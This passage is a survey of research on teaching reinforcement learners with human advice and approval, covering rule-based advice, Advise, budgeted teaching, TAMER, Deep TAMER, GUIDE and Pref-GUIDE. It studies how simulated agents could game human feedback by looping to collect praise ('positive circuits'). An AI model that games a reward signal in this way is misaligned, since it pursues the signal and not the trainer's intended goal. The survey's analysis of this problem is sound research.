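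After that, Q-learning adjusts the rule's weights like any others. Suppose the network valued moving east at 0.6 before the advice, and the rule raises this estimate to 1.04. If moving east is actually worth only 0.7, the estimate is 0.34 too high. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first correction reduces the weight from 0.5 to 0.47, and many such corrections would leave the rule with little influence. Maclin and Shavlik rely on this process to counteract bad advice. It can also refine a rule that is only partly right. If moving east fails only when there is a wall on that side, the rule's unit can acquire a negative weight from the wall sensor and stay off when there is one.

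Gustafson (2000), in *Paper Review #5*, describes the test game. On a 7-by-7 grid, the agent flees enemies, avoids obstacles and collects rewards until an enemy catches it or 500 steps have passed. The researchers trained agents for 1,000 episodes, gave them one of four pieces of advice and trained them for another 2,000. The agents without advice trained for 3,000 episodes, so both groups had the same total. Nandivada gives these results:

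| Advice | Average total reinforcement | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Actions taken before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

Total reinforcement rose by 30% to 52%. Nandivada lists the gains as significant at the 99% confidence level but complains that Maclin and Shavlik did not name their statistical test.

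The other three columns give some evidence about controllability. The advice on eliminating enemies nearly tripled the number of captures, more than any other advice did, and the advice on being surrounded produced the longest survival. So these two rules had their largest effects on the behavior the teacher meant to change. But every rule improved every measure, and much of this improvement seems to be a by-product of staying alive. Agents given the Surrounded advice collected 0.075 rewards per action, while those given any of the other three pieces of advice collected 0.09 to 0.10, about the same as agents given none.

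In a second experiment, Maclin and Shavlik gave the advice after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes. The agents ended up with about the same reinforcement in all three cases, so a teacher can wait to see what the agent does badly before writing a rule. It's less clear how much training the advice saved. Gustafson objected that the new units add weights, which might take more training to refine. The main table compares agents after equal training, so it doesn't show how many episodes an agent without advice would need to reach 1.72, or whether it would ever get there.

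*Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996), the longer version of the work, added an experiment in which giving the learner another piece of advice produced a further gain. Maclin and Shavlik also found that the compiled rules worked better than a naive way of using the same advice.

### Coaching simulated soccer players

Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, wanted people to be able to advise a reinforcement learner in ordinary English. They tested this in keepaway, a part of simulated soccer in which three "keepers" try to keep the ball from two "takers" on a 20-by-20-metre field. The keeper with the ball chooses whether to hold it or pass to a teammate. Keepers earn a constant reward for each time step they keep possession.

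They put the rules in an advice unit separate from the learner's own value estimates. The unit gives each action a value of 0, then adds 2.0 if a rule recommends the action in the current situation or subtracts 2.0 if a rule advises against it. The learner adds this value to its own estimate. For example, if it values holding at 9 and passing at 10, advice to hold raises the value of holding to 11. If holding turns out badly, the learner can lower its own estimate until the advice no longer changes its choice. The effect is much like giving advised actions higher starting values, which is also how potential-based shaping over actions works.

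Kuhlmann and colleagues wrote four rules after watching the players train, and described them as "first thoughts":

- Hold Advice: hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres.
- Quadrant Advice: pass to a teammate in another quarter of the field if there are no opponents there.
- Lane Advice: pass to a teammate if there are no opponents in a triangular lane between the two players.
- Edge Advice: do not pass if both players are in the same 5-metre strip along the edge.

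They ran each rule five times, for up to about 30 hours of training, and compared the results with five runs without advice. Hold Advice and Quadrant Advice consistently led to longer possession. Lane Advice helped less, and Edge Advice clearly helped in perhaps one run out of five. Since the people who wrote the Edge rule had built the system and watched it play, its poor results show how easily sensible advice can fail to help.

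To the researchers' surprise, the two best rules improved the keepers' performance without making them learn faster. One possible reason is that the advice unit used the full state of the game, while the learner had only 13 distances and angles. None of these identifies the quarters of the field, so the learner may have been unable to discover the Quadrant rule. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 13 numbers include the distance to the nearest opponent, which is all Hold Advice requires.

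With two or more rules active at once, the keepers usually still did better than without advice, but not as well as with a single rule. Kuhlmann and colleagues suspect that conflicting rules cancel each other out. If no opponent is within 8 metres and the lane to a teammate is free, Hold Advice adds 2.0 to holding and Lane Advice adds 2.0 to passing, so the difference between the two values doesn't change. Maclin and Shavlik's gain from a second piece of advice therefore doesn't necessarily extend to other ways of combining rules.

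Every rule stayed active for the whole run, so the experiments didn't test whether a teacher could withdraw one. The design suggests that deleting a bad rule could leave the learner undervaluing an action. If the rule had added 2.0 to the action and the learner had lowered its own estimate by 2.0 to compensate, the action would be undervalued by 2.0 until the learner had tried it often enough to correct the estimate.

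The English part of the project remained separate from the soccer part, in which the keepers received advice already written in a formal coaching language. The rule about holding the ball, for instance, had to specify a region around the player with an inner radius of 0, an outer radius of 8 and an angle from 0 to 360 degrees. For the English part, the researchers translated 500 statements from the formal language into English and trained a program to translate them back. It got about a third of new sentences completely right, and most of the others mostly right.

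### Preferences that fade with experience

Adding 2.0 is a rather arbitrary way to express "hold the ball". It might overwhelm the learner's estimates in a game with small rewards and have no effect in one with large rewards. In 2005 Maclin and colleagues brought knowledge-based kernel regression, which treats advice as a soft constraint, into reinforcement learning. They later extended it so that the teacher only has to state that one action is better than another under certain conditions. The learner then fits its action values to both the advice and its experience.

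Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2006), in *Advice-based Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the calculation. The learner plays 25 games at a time, then chooses the weights of its value estimates to minimise

size of the model + (data weight × disagreement with experience) + (advice weight × disagreement with advice).

The first term favours simple models. In the last term, for example, advice to shoot instead of moving ahead when the goal is at most 10 units away becomes a requirement that Q(shoot) exceed Q(move ahead) by at least a small margin, β, whenever the goal is within that distance.

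Suppose β is 0.1, and the learner's estimates from experience are 0.30 for shooting and 0.35 for moving ahead. The estimate for shooting is then 0.15 less than the advice requires. The learner can accept a penalty for ignoring the advice, or adjust its estimates by a total of 0.15 and accept a penalty for fitting its experience badly. Following the advice brings the smaller penalty if the estimates rest on a handful of shots, while ignoring it does if they rest on hundreds. In between, the learner may follow the advice in part.

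Torrey and colleagues also halved the advice weight every 1,000 games, so after 5,000 games it had fallen to about 3% of its original value. This protects the learner from bad advice, but good advice fades at the same rate.

Withdrawing a rule should be easier here than in the other two systems, since the learner recalculates its weights after every batch and someone could leave the constraint out. The rule would still have some influence for a while, because the learner uses its current model to estimate the action values in its training data.

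The group used this method mainly to reuse knowledge from one task in another. In 2005 Torrey, Walker and colleagues converted the model an agent had learned in one task into advice for a related one. *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking* (Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues, 2009) describes a program that searched records of the first task for general rules about when an action succeeds. A keepaway player might learn to pass if an opponent is near and a teammate is open. The rule would then serve as advice in BreakAway, where the players have ten seconds to score and earn a reward of 1 only for a goal.

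A person still had to specify which players and objects in the two games correspond, and could add hints about the differences. Players in Keepaway have no reason to pass in any particular direction, so useful hints for BreakAway would be to pass towards the goal when possible and to shoot when close to it. Torrey and colleagues report that the method substantially sped up learning across three soccer tasks. This is good evidence that the advice-taking algorithm can use imperfect rules, but weaker evidence about human advice, because the program generated most of the rules itself and could do so only after an agent had learned the first task.

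### Approval from a teacher who makes mistakes

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, worked with evaluative feedback instead of rules. Their teacher labels actions "right" or "wrong" and is sometimes mistaken. Their algorithm, Advise, estimates from these labels how likely it is that an action is the right one in a given state:

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

Here C is the probability that any one label is correct, and Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for that action in that state. With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, the result is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94.

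The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the action is equally likely to be good or bad at first and the teacher's mistakes are independent of each other. With C = 0.8, a "right" label is four times as likely for a good action as for a bad one, so each "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is good by four, and each "wrong" label divides them by four. This means only the difference between the two counts matters, so five "right" labels and three "wrong" ones give the same 0.94 as two "right" labels alone. Advise then multiplies these probabilities by those the agent has derived from reward, as the first section described for the robot at the rug.

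The formula gives an action without any labels a probability of 0.5 whatever C is, because Δ = 0. If no action in a state has a label, all the actions get the same factor, and the agent acts on what it has learned from reward.

Advise also gives an unreliable teacher less influence, so it can tolerate a poor teacher but doesn't learn much from one. If C is 0.55, two net approvals give a probability of only 0.60, and it takes 11 to pass 0.90. Such a teacher gives only ten net correct labels in every hundred, so 11 net approvals require about 110 labels for one action in one state. A teacher who is right 80% of the time needs only two net approvals to pass 0.90, which takes three or four labels.

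Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on the games Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher, varying how often the teacher gave feedback and how often the feedback was right. In several of these conditions, Advise outperformed earlier methods, which convert feedback into rewards or values. It was also robust to infrequent and inconsistent feedback, and it doesn't require the designer to tune the size of a bonus.

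A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, disputed the contrast with earlier methods, arguing that counting labels in effect turns them into values. This is a fair comment on the wording, but the difference matters in practice. Advise never adds the counts to the agent's reward, so the agent can't collect praise by repeating a loop of actions.

A more serious limitation is that Advise assumes the teacher makes mistakes at random. A program that flips one label in five at random fits this assumption, but a person may make the same mistake every time, which misleads Advise just as a systematic misreading misleads HELiX. Suppose the teacher can't see the rug, and labels the step onto it "right" and the step up "wrong" five times each. With C = 0.8, Advise will favour the rug by about 1,000 to 1. This can happen even if the teacher's overall error rate is low, since they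 might be right about every other square in the room.

### When to spend a limited amount of advice

People also have limited patience, so Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, gave a teacher a fixed number of suggestions and studied when it should use them. The teacher was a trained agent that advised a student agent by naming the action it would take in the student's place. It could make 1,000 suggestions in Pac-Man, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, and 100 in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill.

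The experiments compared four ways of using the advice budget. In early advising, the teacher gives all its advice in the first states the student meets. In importance advising, it saves advice for states where the choice of action matters. In mistake correcting, the student announces its next action, and the teacher gives advice only if the state is important and the action is wrong. In predictive advising, the teacher guesses the student's next action from its past behaviour, so the student doesn't have to announce it.

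Torrey and Taylor define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst actions,

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a),

using the teacher's action values. In the room with the rug, a teacher that knows the best route values going up from the square just left of the rug at 0.66 and stepping onto the rug at 0, so the state has an importance of 0.66. At the starting square, the best action is worth 0.59 and the worst 0.48, because the robot can always make up for a wasted move. The importance there is only 0.11, and a teacher with few suggestions would do better to keep them for the rug.

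In Pac-Man, the effect of advice depended on the features the student used to describe the game. Students with 16 simple features could reach about 2,600 points a game, and even early advice helped them a great deal. Students with 7 carefully designed features could reach about 3,800. When their teacher used the same 7 features, 1,000 suggestions at the start made no significant difference compared with no advice. The same number produced a significant improvement when the teacher gave them only in important states, and a larger one when it gave them only to correct mistakes. In the best versions, the teacher spread its advice on important states over 20 games and its corrections over 100.

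Predictive advising also beat importance advising when the teacher and student were alike and the teacher predicted the student's actions correctly 79% to 86% of the time. When a 7-feature teacher taught a 16-feature student, the accuracy dropped to 61%, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising. In Mountain Car, the teacher predicted only about half the student's actions correctly, and the differences between methods were smaller.

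A weaker teacher could still help a stronger student. The 16-feature agents significantly improved the learning of 7-feature students through mistake correcting and predictive advising, and the students later outscored their teachers. Early and importance advising had no significant effect in this pairing, and none of the teachers harmed the students' learning.

Two choices in the experiment favour advice. Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each pair of agents and reported the best, while early advising had no threshold to tune, so part of its disadvantage may come from this selection. They also started the students with low action values, after finding that high ones made advice less effective. If every action in the room starts with a value of 1, a robot that follows the advice to go up gets no immediate reward and lowers the value of going up to 0.95 (with a learning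 rate of 0.5). The untried actions now look better, so the robot avoids repeating the one the teacher recommended.

### The work behind each signal

Mistake correcting made the best use of the budget, but the budget covers only the advice the teacher gives. To correct mistakes over 100 games of up to 2,000 steps each, a teacher has to check as many as 200,000 announced actions. A program can do this with almost no effort. A person who needed one second per action would spend 55 hours checking, plus 50 minutes giving the 1,000 suggestions if each took three seconds. Early advising requires only the 50 minutes. With predictive advising, the student doesn't have to announce its actions, but someone still has to watch for the important moments.

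A person would also have to judge importance without a table of action values. Many people can probably tell a tense moment in Pac-Man from a calm one, though their judgments might not match the formula. Torrey and Taylor write that research on human teachers tends to concentrate on compensating for human error, which was not an important issue when the teachers were agents. Their teacher program knew a complete policy and applied it the same way every time. Someone had to train it on the task first, and the student's learning curve doesn't include those training steps. Leaving them out is reasonable if one teacher serves many students, or if the students are eventually people, which was Torrey and Taylor's long-term aim. A single new agent on a new task would have no trained teacher.

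The experiments with written advice have a similar gap. Maclin and Shavlik's language lets a teacher write "surrounded", but someone first has to define the word in terms of the agent's sensors. Kuhlmann and colleagues chose an 8-metre radius after watching the keepers play, and they knew which actions the keepers could take. They reported the hours of training for each rule, but not how long they spent watching the players, thinking of the rule and writing it. A soccer coach with no programming experience might have thought of better rules but been unable to enter any of them, especially with a parser that got two sentences in three at least partly wrong.

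## TAMER and experiments in which people judge each action

A soccer coach who can't write a rule in a formal language can still see whether a player has just made a good move. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), an agent learns from such judgements. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve of an action and another to disapprove, and the agent gets no other reward. Knox and Stone argued that this demands less of people than writing advice or demonstrating the task, because a trainer may know that the agent has done badly without being able to say why. They also tested the method with human trainers, so the results include how long people were willing to teach and how much trainers differed.

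### Predicting the trainer's approval

TAMER learns a function H(s,a), which predicts how much the trainer would approve of action a in state s. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It predicts the approval for each available action.
2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. If the trainer presses a key, it moves its prediction for that action towards the signal.
4. If the trainer does nothing, it leaves its predictions alone, since the trainer may have looked away or gone home satisfied.

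If the agent kept its predictions in a table, the third step would be

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [h − H(s,a)],

where h is the trainer's signal, for example +1 or −1, and α is the learning rate. In practice TAMER predicts approval from features of the situation, so that one signal also changes the predictions for similar situations.

Suppose all predictions start at zero and the robot, on the square just left of the rug, steps right. With α = 0.5, a disapproval of −1 lowers H for that step to −0.5. The other four actions now have higher predictions, so the robot tries one of them on the next attempt. TAMER always takes the action with the highest prediction, so it explores when the trainer's disapproval lowers that prediction below another action's.

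The update looks like the one in Q-learning without the term for future reward. Knox and Stone describe how to convert Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, into TAMER by replacing the reward with the trainer's signal and setting the discount factor γ to 0. The agent therefore looks no further ahead than the next judgement. They argue that the trainer has already considered the consequences. For example, a trainer approves of a step towards the far wall because it leads to the door, so the agent doesn't have to work that out.

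A TAMER robot also has no incentive to pace up and down for praise, because it compares only the approval it expects for its next move. On the top-left square, going down has never earned approval, so one approval for going right is enough to send it along the wall.

TAMER's disadvantage is that the trainer has to judge nearly every action. If the trainer approves only of the last move, through the door, TAMER learns nothing about the five moves before it except what carries over from similar squares. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, acknowledge that the trainer "must micromanage the agent's behavior".

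### Giving credit for a late signal

In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, which gave trainers time to judge each placement. In Mountain Car, the task with the underpowered car, it chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds. By the time a trainer pressed a key, the agent had already taken another action, so it had to work out which action the trainer was judging.

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) assumed that each signal refers to a single recent step and that the trainer's delay is random. For Mountain Car, they took every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds to be equally likely. They gave each step credit equal to the probability that the trainer meant that step.

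Suppose the trainer presses the key just as a step ends. That step covers the last 0.15 seconds, which is too recent for anyone to have reacted to, so it gets a credit of 0. The step before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago. Of that step, 0.10 seconds fall within the range of possible delays, which is 0.4 seconds long, so it gets 0.10 / 0.4 = 0.25. The two steps before that lie entirely within the range, and each gets 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375.

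The agent then compares the signal with a weighted average of its predictions. If it predicted approval of 0.2, 0 and 0.4 for the three steps with credit, the average is

0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0 + 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.20.

An approval of +1 is 0.80 more than that. With a learning rate of 0.1, and assuming the three steps share no features, the predictions rise by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03. At least two of these steps get undeserved credit, but over many signals the action the trainer keeps approving of should accumulate the most credit. This takes far less guesswork than assigning credit for a reward at the end of an attempt.

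### Nine Tetris trainers and nineteen for Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five had a background in artificial intelligence, and four had no technical training. Knox and Stone asked them to get the agent to clear as many lines as possible, and offered whoever trained the best player a choice of vodka or a dinner. They didn't tell the trainers how the agent learned, but they did coach them, for example to withhold praise until the agent did what they wanted and then to reward it heavily. The trainers practised for two runs, and the results come from the third, which took about 15 minutes.

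By the third game, the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that had learned Tetris without a trainer:

| Learner | Lines in game 3 | Lines at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning (RRL-KBR) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
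| Cross-entropy search (CE+RL) | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

So TAMER learned much faster at the start, but the genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines.

The comparison is rough because other researchers had built the four competing learners, mostly to reach a high final score. The zero for policy iteration is doubtful, since Knox and Stone write in the same paper that it started from hand-set weights that already cleared about 30 lines a game. An earlier version of the relational learner had reached about 42 lines in its third game, but its developers rejected it because by the fifth it had lost what it had learned. Counting games also favours TAMER somewhat, because a better player places more pieces in each game. Clearing 66 lines takes at least 165 pieces, whereas a player who clears none fills the board with about 50. Even so, TAMER's early advantage is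 much too large for these problems to explain, since the genetic algorithm played 500 games without improving.

The exact figure of 65.89 means little, since it averages one game from each of nine trainers and Tetris scores vary widely. In the ninth game, one agent cleared 809 lines, which added about 90 lines to that game's average.

Feedback fell sharply after the third game, and most trainers had stopped giving it by the end of the fifth, saying that they didn't think they could make the agent play any better. The features used to describe the board don't explain this limit, because other researchers had reached far higher scores with a simple weighted sum of much the same features. Knox and Stone suspected that the cause was adjusting the weights in small steps of constant size. They also thought that a weighted sum might be good enough to rank moves but too simple to predict a person's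 approval.

In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone told trainers to drive the car until they had a clear idea of the fastest way up the hill. Nineteen people then trained three agents each, for up to 20 episodes per agent, with the first agent counted as practice. Knox and Stone compared the results with two versions of Sarsa that they ran themselves, one tuned to do well over 3 episodes and the other over 20.

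On average, the TAMER agents reached the goal sooner than the 3-episode version of Sarsa throughout. They also did better than the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, then about equally well. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or slightly better. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. Knox and Stone chose the best and worst trainers using the same runs they then compared, so luck probably accounts for some of the difference.

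TAMER's advantage over Sarsa was much smaller than in Tetris, but the comparison was also stricter. It favoured Sarsa in one way, because Knox and Stone tuned Sarsa over at least fifty rounds of trial runs that its learning curve leaves out. TAMER's curve also leaves out the practice run and the time people spent learning to drive the car.

### Who decides what counts as good

TAMER doesn't need a reward function, so a person can in principle teach it any behaviour that its features can express. The two experiments provide only limited evidence of this. Knox and Stone gave every trainer a goal that a program could score, such as clearing lines, and measured how well the agents met it. The results show that people could convey a goal through approval alone, but the trainers never had to teach a behaviour of their own choosing or change it later.

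Knox, Stone and Breazeal report using the same method to teach Nexi, a mobile robot, to follow its trainer and to avoid them, without coding a reward for either behaviour. Teaching opposite behaviours is a better test of controllability than achieving a high score. However, they describe the demonstration only briefly and give no success rates or training times. Their account also doesn't show whether a robot keeps an old behaviour while learning a new one, and in later trials on a TurtleBot, another mobile robot, TAMER tended to forget what it had learned.

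### Adding the task's own reward

When a task has a coded reward, TAMER ignores it. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) described a person's feedback as flawed but rich in information. They considered the task's reward flawless because it defines success, though it carries little information. An agent might therefore use the feedback to learn quickly and the reward to improve beyond what the trainer could teach.

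They took two approval models from the Mountain Car experiment, one from a trainer near the middle of the nineteen and one from the best. They then tried eight ways of using each model to help a Sarsa agent, which trained for 500 episodes. Four of the eight are enough to show the differences:

- Reward shaping adds the predicted approval to the reward.
- A potential-based version uses the highest predicted approval in each state as its potential.
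- Control sharing lets the approval model choose some of the actions outright.
- Action biasing adds the predicted approval to the action values, but only at the moment of choosing an action.

Action biasing worked best overall. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + w H(s,a),

and w shrinks by 2% after every episode. After 100 episodes w is at 13% of its initial value, and after 500 it has practically no effect. The approval model sends the agent to promising places early on, while Q, which the agent updates from the task's reward alone, remains an honest estimate of what its actions are worth.

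With the typical trainer's model, action biasing and several other methods beat both Sarsa and TAMER, over the whole run and at its end. Sarsa alone didn't catch up with most of these methods even after 1,000 episodes. The best trainer's model was harder to improve on. Several combinations outperformed it by the end of the run, but only action biasing and control sharing also collected more reward over the whole run.

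The potential-based version had the least effect of the eight. Knox and Stone concluded that people's feedback indicates which action is better in a given state but gives little information about which states are better. They also acknowledged that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about how good a state is.

These results show that approval and reward together can outperform either alone, but not that combining them would have improved the best performance in Tetris. Knox and Stone used Mountain Car because it was the only task on which both TAMER and this type of reinforcement learning were known to work. They also tried several strengths for each method and reported the best, which a user with a new task couldn't do without extra trials.

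Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, addressed part of this by testing four of the methods at a range of strengths and on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, and they worked at more of the strengths tested. Reward shaping made no significant difference to pole balancing even at its best strength. Methods did better the more they influenced the choice of action and the less they interfered with the learned values. This supports Najar and Chetouani's view that advice works best when applied close to the policy, though the approval model for the cart came from a single trainer, one of the two researchers.

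In these experiments the person finished teaching before the agent began to learn from reward. The 2012 work also let a trainer step in at any time. This makes it harder to decide how much influence the approval model should have, because the trainer may have just corrected the agent in one situation but given no feedback on others. The agent therefore records the situations in which it was recently trained. The approval model has a strong influence in similar situations and a weak one elsewhere, and its influence fades everywhere if the trainer stops.

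The agents trained this way did better than Sarsa in every condition. In pole balancing, even the weakest combination received almost twice Sarsa's reward. Teaching from the first episode gave the best results, but teaching also helped after the agent had practised alone for 20 or 25 episodes. However, each condition had only three runs, and one of the researchers did all the training, so Knox and Stone didn't claim statistical significance.

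With these combinations, as with potential-based bonuses, the task's reward determines what the agent eventually does, so a trainer can't rely on them to teach a behaviour that the reward doesn't favour.

### Learning to look further ahead

Another way to reduce the trainer's work is to let the agent plan. If it could add up predicted approval over many future steps, the trainer might only have to show it where the goal is. But people tend to give more praise than blame. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone identified this bias as a cause of positive circuits, loops like the one at the left-hand wall in which the agent can collect praise forever. Two thirds of the trainers in that study created at least one. An agent that valued future praise as highly as present praise would have stayed in the loop and never gone to the goal.

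In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone had an agent move around a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. They removed the problem by sending the agent straight back to the start when it reached the goal and letting it carry on. Normally, the attempt ends at the goal, so the agent can receive no more praise.

Suppose a trainer gives 1 for every move along the shortest route, which takes 19 moves, and the agent also knows a loop that earns 0.5 per move. With γ = 0.99, staying in the loop forever is worth 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. If the attempt ends at the goal, the route is worth only 17.4, so the agent stays in the loop. If the agent can repeat the route from the start, it earns 1 per move forever, which is worth 100, so it follows the route.

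Knox and Stone recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, about 20 for each of five discount factors (γ). With the continuing task, agents that considered judgements far into the future reached the goal about as reliably as those that considered only the next one. The agents differed when Knox and Stone changed the situation after training. They started the successful agents from ten squares off the shortest route, and 18 of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. When they blocked the route near the goal, 9 of those 19 found another way round. Only one of the 14 agents with γ = 0.9 did so, and none with lower values did.

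This suggests that some agents had learned where the goal was, as well as a sequence of approved moves. Such agents would be easier to control, since a trainer wouldn't have to start again whenever the layout changed. But more than half of the far-sighted agents still failed when the route was blocked. Knox and Stone also note that agents with different discount factors may have visited different squares during training, which could explain part of the far-sighted agents' advantage from unfamiliar starting points.

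The method was also hard to scale. The agent recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per move, which is possible with 30 squares but not in Tetris. When Knox and Stone replaced this with a planner that concentrated on nearby squares, the median number of steps needed to first reach the goal rose from 70 to 250. The likely cause was again the excess of praise. Squares near the agent gained positive values while distant ones stayed at zero, so the agent kept returning to places it already knew.

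### Deep TAMER and Atari Bowling

TAMER's simple weighted sums depend on someone choosing good features, such as the column heights in Tetris. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced these sums with a deep neural network that works directly from the screen, and tested it on Atari Bowling. In this game, the player positions the ball, releases it and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. The maximum score is 270, and several deep reinforcement learning methods had reached only 35 to 70 after days of training.

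A large network would normally need far more signals than a person can give. Warnell and colleagues reduced this problem in two ways. Before any person was involved, they trained part of the network on screens from random play to compress two images, totaling 51,200 pixels, into 100 numbers. They also stored every signal and reused it many times. The agent updated its predictions whenever the trainer pressed a key, and again every 10 steps using stored signals.

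Nine people trained agents for 15 minutes each, after playing two games and practising as trainers for 10 minutes. A session produced around 1,000 signals. On average, the agents passed the trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine agents outscored their trainers, and the other three matched them. Five other people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same screens, but these agents learned nothing useful. Two deep reinforcement learning methods, Double DQN and A3C, also learned nothing useful in 15 minutes.

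An agent can therefore outplay its trainer, as one would expect if judging a throw is easier than making it. Training also took far fewer environment steps. At 20 steps per second, 15 minutes is 18,000 steps, whereas 50 to 100 million steps of learning from reward alone had failed to produce a good bowler. The 18,000 steps don't include the random play used to prepare the network. Warnell and colleagues didn't test a reinforcement learner with the same prepared network, so it's unclear how much the preparation contributed.

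Bowling also suits this kind of teaching unusually well. Only a few choices in each throw matter, the pins fall some time later, and a person can see at once whether the ball is on course. Later evidence suggests that the long delay before the reward caused much of the difficulty. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used a modified version in which the agent makes one decision per throw, choosing the starting position, the moment to steer and the direction, and gets its reward right after the throw. There, methods with and without a trainer performed about equally well.

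### Fifty trainers with a mouse

In GUIDE, trainers rate the agent continuously, from −1 to 1, by moving a mouse pointer over a window, instead of pressing keys as in TAMER. Unlike a TAMER agent, the GUIDE agent adds each rating to the task's reward and learns from the sum with DDPG, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Meanwhile, a second network learns to predict the ratings and takes over rating the agent when the person leaves.

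Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no knowledge of the tasks or the algorithm. Besides Bowling, the agents learned to find a treasure in a maze they could only partly see, and to catch a fleeing opponent in a similar maze. The agents received a reward of −1 for every step and +10 for success. The participants gave feedback for 10 minutes per task, and training continued for another 10 minutes without them.

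On the two maze tasks, GUIDE achieved a success rate up to 30% higher than DDPG without a trainer and matched DDPG's performance in half the training time. It also beat a version of Deep TAMER adapted to these tasks by up to 40 percentage points on average across all 50 trainers. But that version learned from ratings alone, while GUIDE also had the task's reward, so the comparison can't show whether GUIDE's way of using ratings is better.

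GUIDE's success is somewhat surprising, since adding approval to the reward didn't help with pole balancing in 2012. This may be because attempts in the maze lasted at most 15 seconds and every step was penalized, so an agent could gain little by wandering to collect praise. The ratings also seem to have helped mainly with exploration. Agents with a trainer learned to uncover the maze faster during the first 10 minutes, but those without one explored about equally well later. Zhang and colleagues didn't test action biasing, so its value for deep networks on these tasks remains unknown.

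As in Mountain Car, the results depended on the trainer. The 15 people with the highest scores on a set of cognitive tests, such as mentally rotating shapes, trained better agents than the group as a whole. Their agents still did slightly worse than those trained with a reward that experts had written by hand, which encouraged exploring and then getting closer to the target. If someone can write such a reward, it may not be worth having a person train the agent for 10 minutes.

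Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused the ratings from these 50 people to improve the stage after the person leaves. They found that a trainer often gave very different ratings to nearly identical clips at different times, which they attribute to rising expectations. For example, a trainer might rate standing still at −0.2 in the first minute and exploring at −0.2 in the eighth, because by then the trainer expects the agent to head for the treasure. A network that predicts ratings would learn that the two are equally good. The inconsistency could also come from inattention or from the clips, which contain only three images and may omit what the trainer was reacting to.

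The method compares ratings only within windows of 10, or about five seconds. Each window gives 45 pairs, and the agent learns which clip in each pair the trainer preferred, treating very close ratings as ties. This turns live ratings into the kind of comparisons that developers use to train reward models for language models. The method beat GUIDE on all three tasks with the 15 highest-scoring trainers, but with all 50 it did slightly worse at finding the treasure, so it didn't solve the problem of poor trainers.

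Ji and Chen then let the 50 trainers' models vote on each pair. Agents trained on the votes did better than GUIDE on every task, and on the two maze tasks they also outperformed the experts' handwritten reward. This is the strongest evidence in this line of work that people's judgements can improve final performance as well as early learning. But each maze task took 10 minutes of teaching from each of 50 people, more than eight hours in total, whereas one person had spent 15 minutes teaching a Tetris agent.

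## COACH and experiments on what people mean by praise and blame

TAMER learns a single score for each action in each situation, so it works best if trainers judge each action consistently. But the ratings people gave GUIDE agents drifted during training, possibly because the trainers came to expect more. Other experiments, on what people mean when they reward or punish a learner, led to COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which assumes that people judge an action against the agent's current behaviour.

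### Rewards for what the robot should do next

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The robot used Q-learning, and its kitchen had about 10,000 states. Teachers could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about that object, although the learning algorithm did not use this information.

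The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many teachers used them to suggest what Sophie should do next. Eight of the 18 gave fewer than half of their object rewards for the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen people rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was still empty on the shelf, when there was nothing to praise yet. They probably meant "pick this up", but Q-learning credited the reward to whatever Sophie had just done, such as turning towards the shelf.

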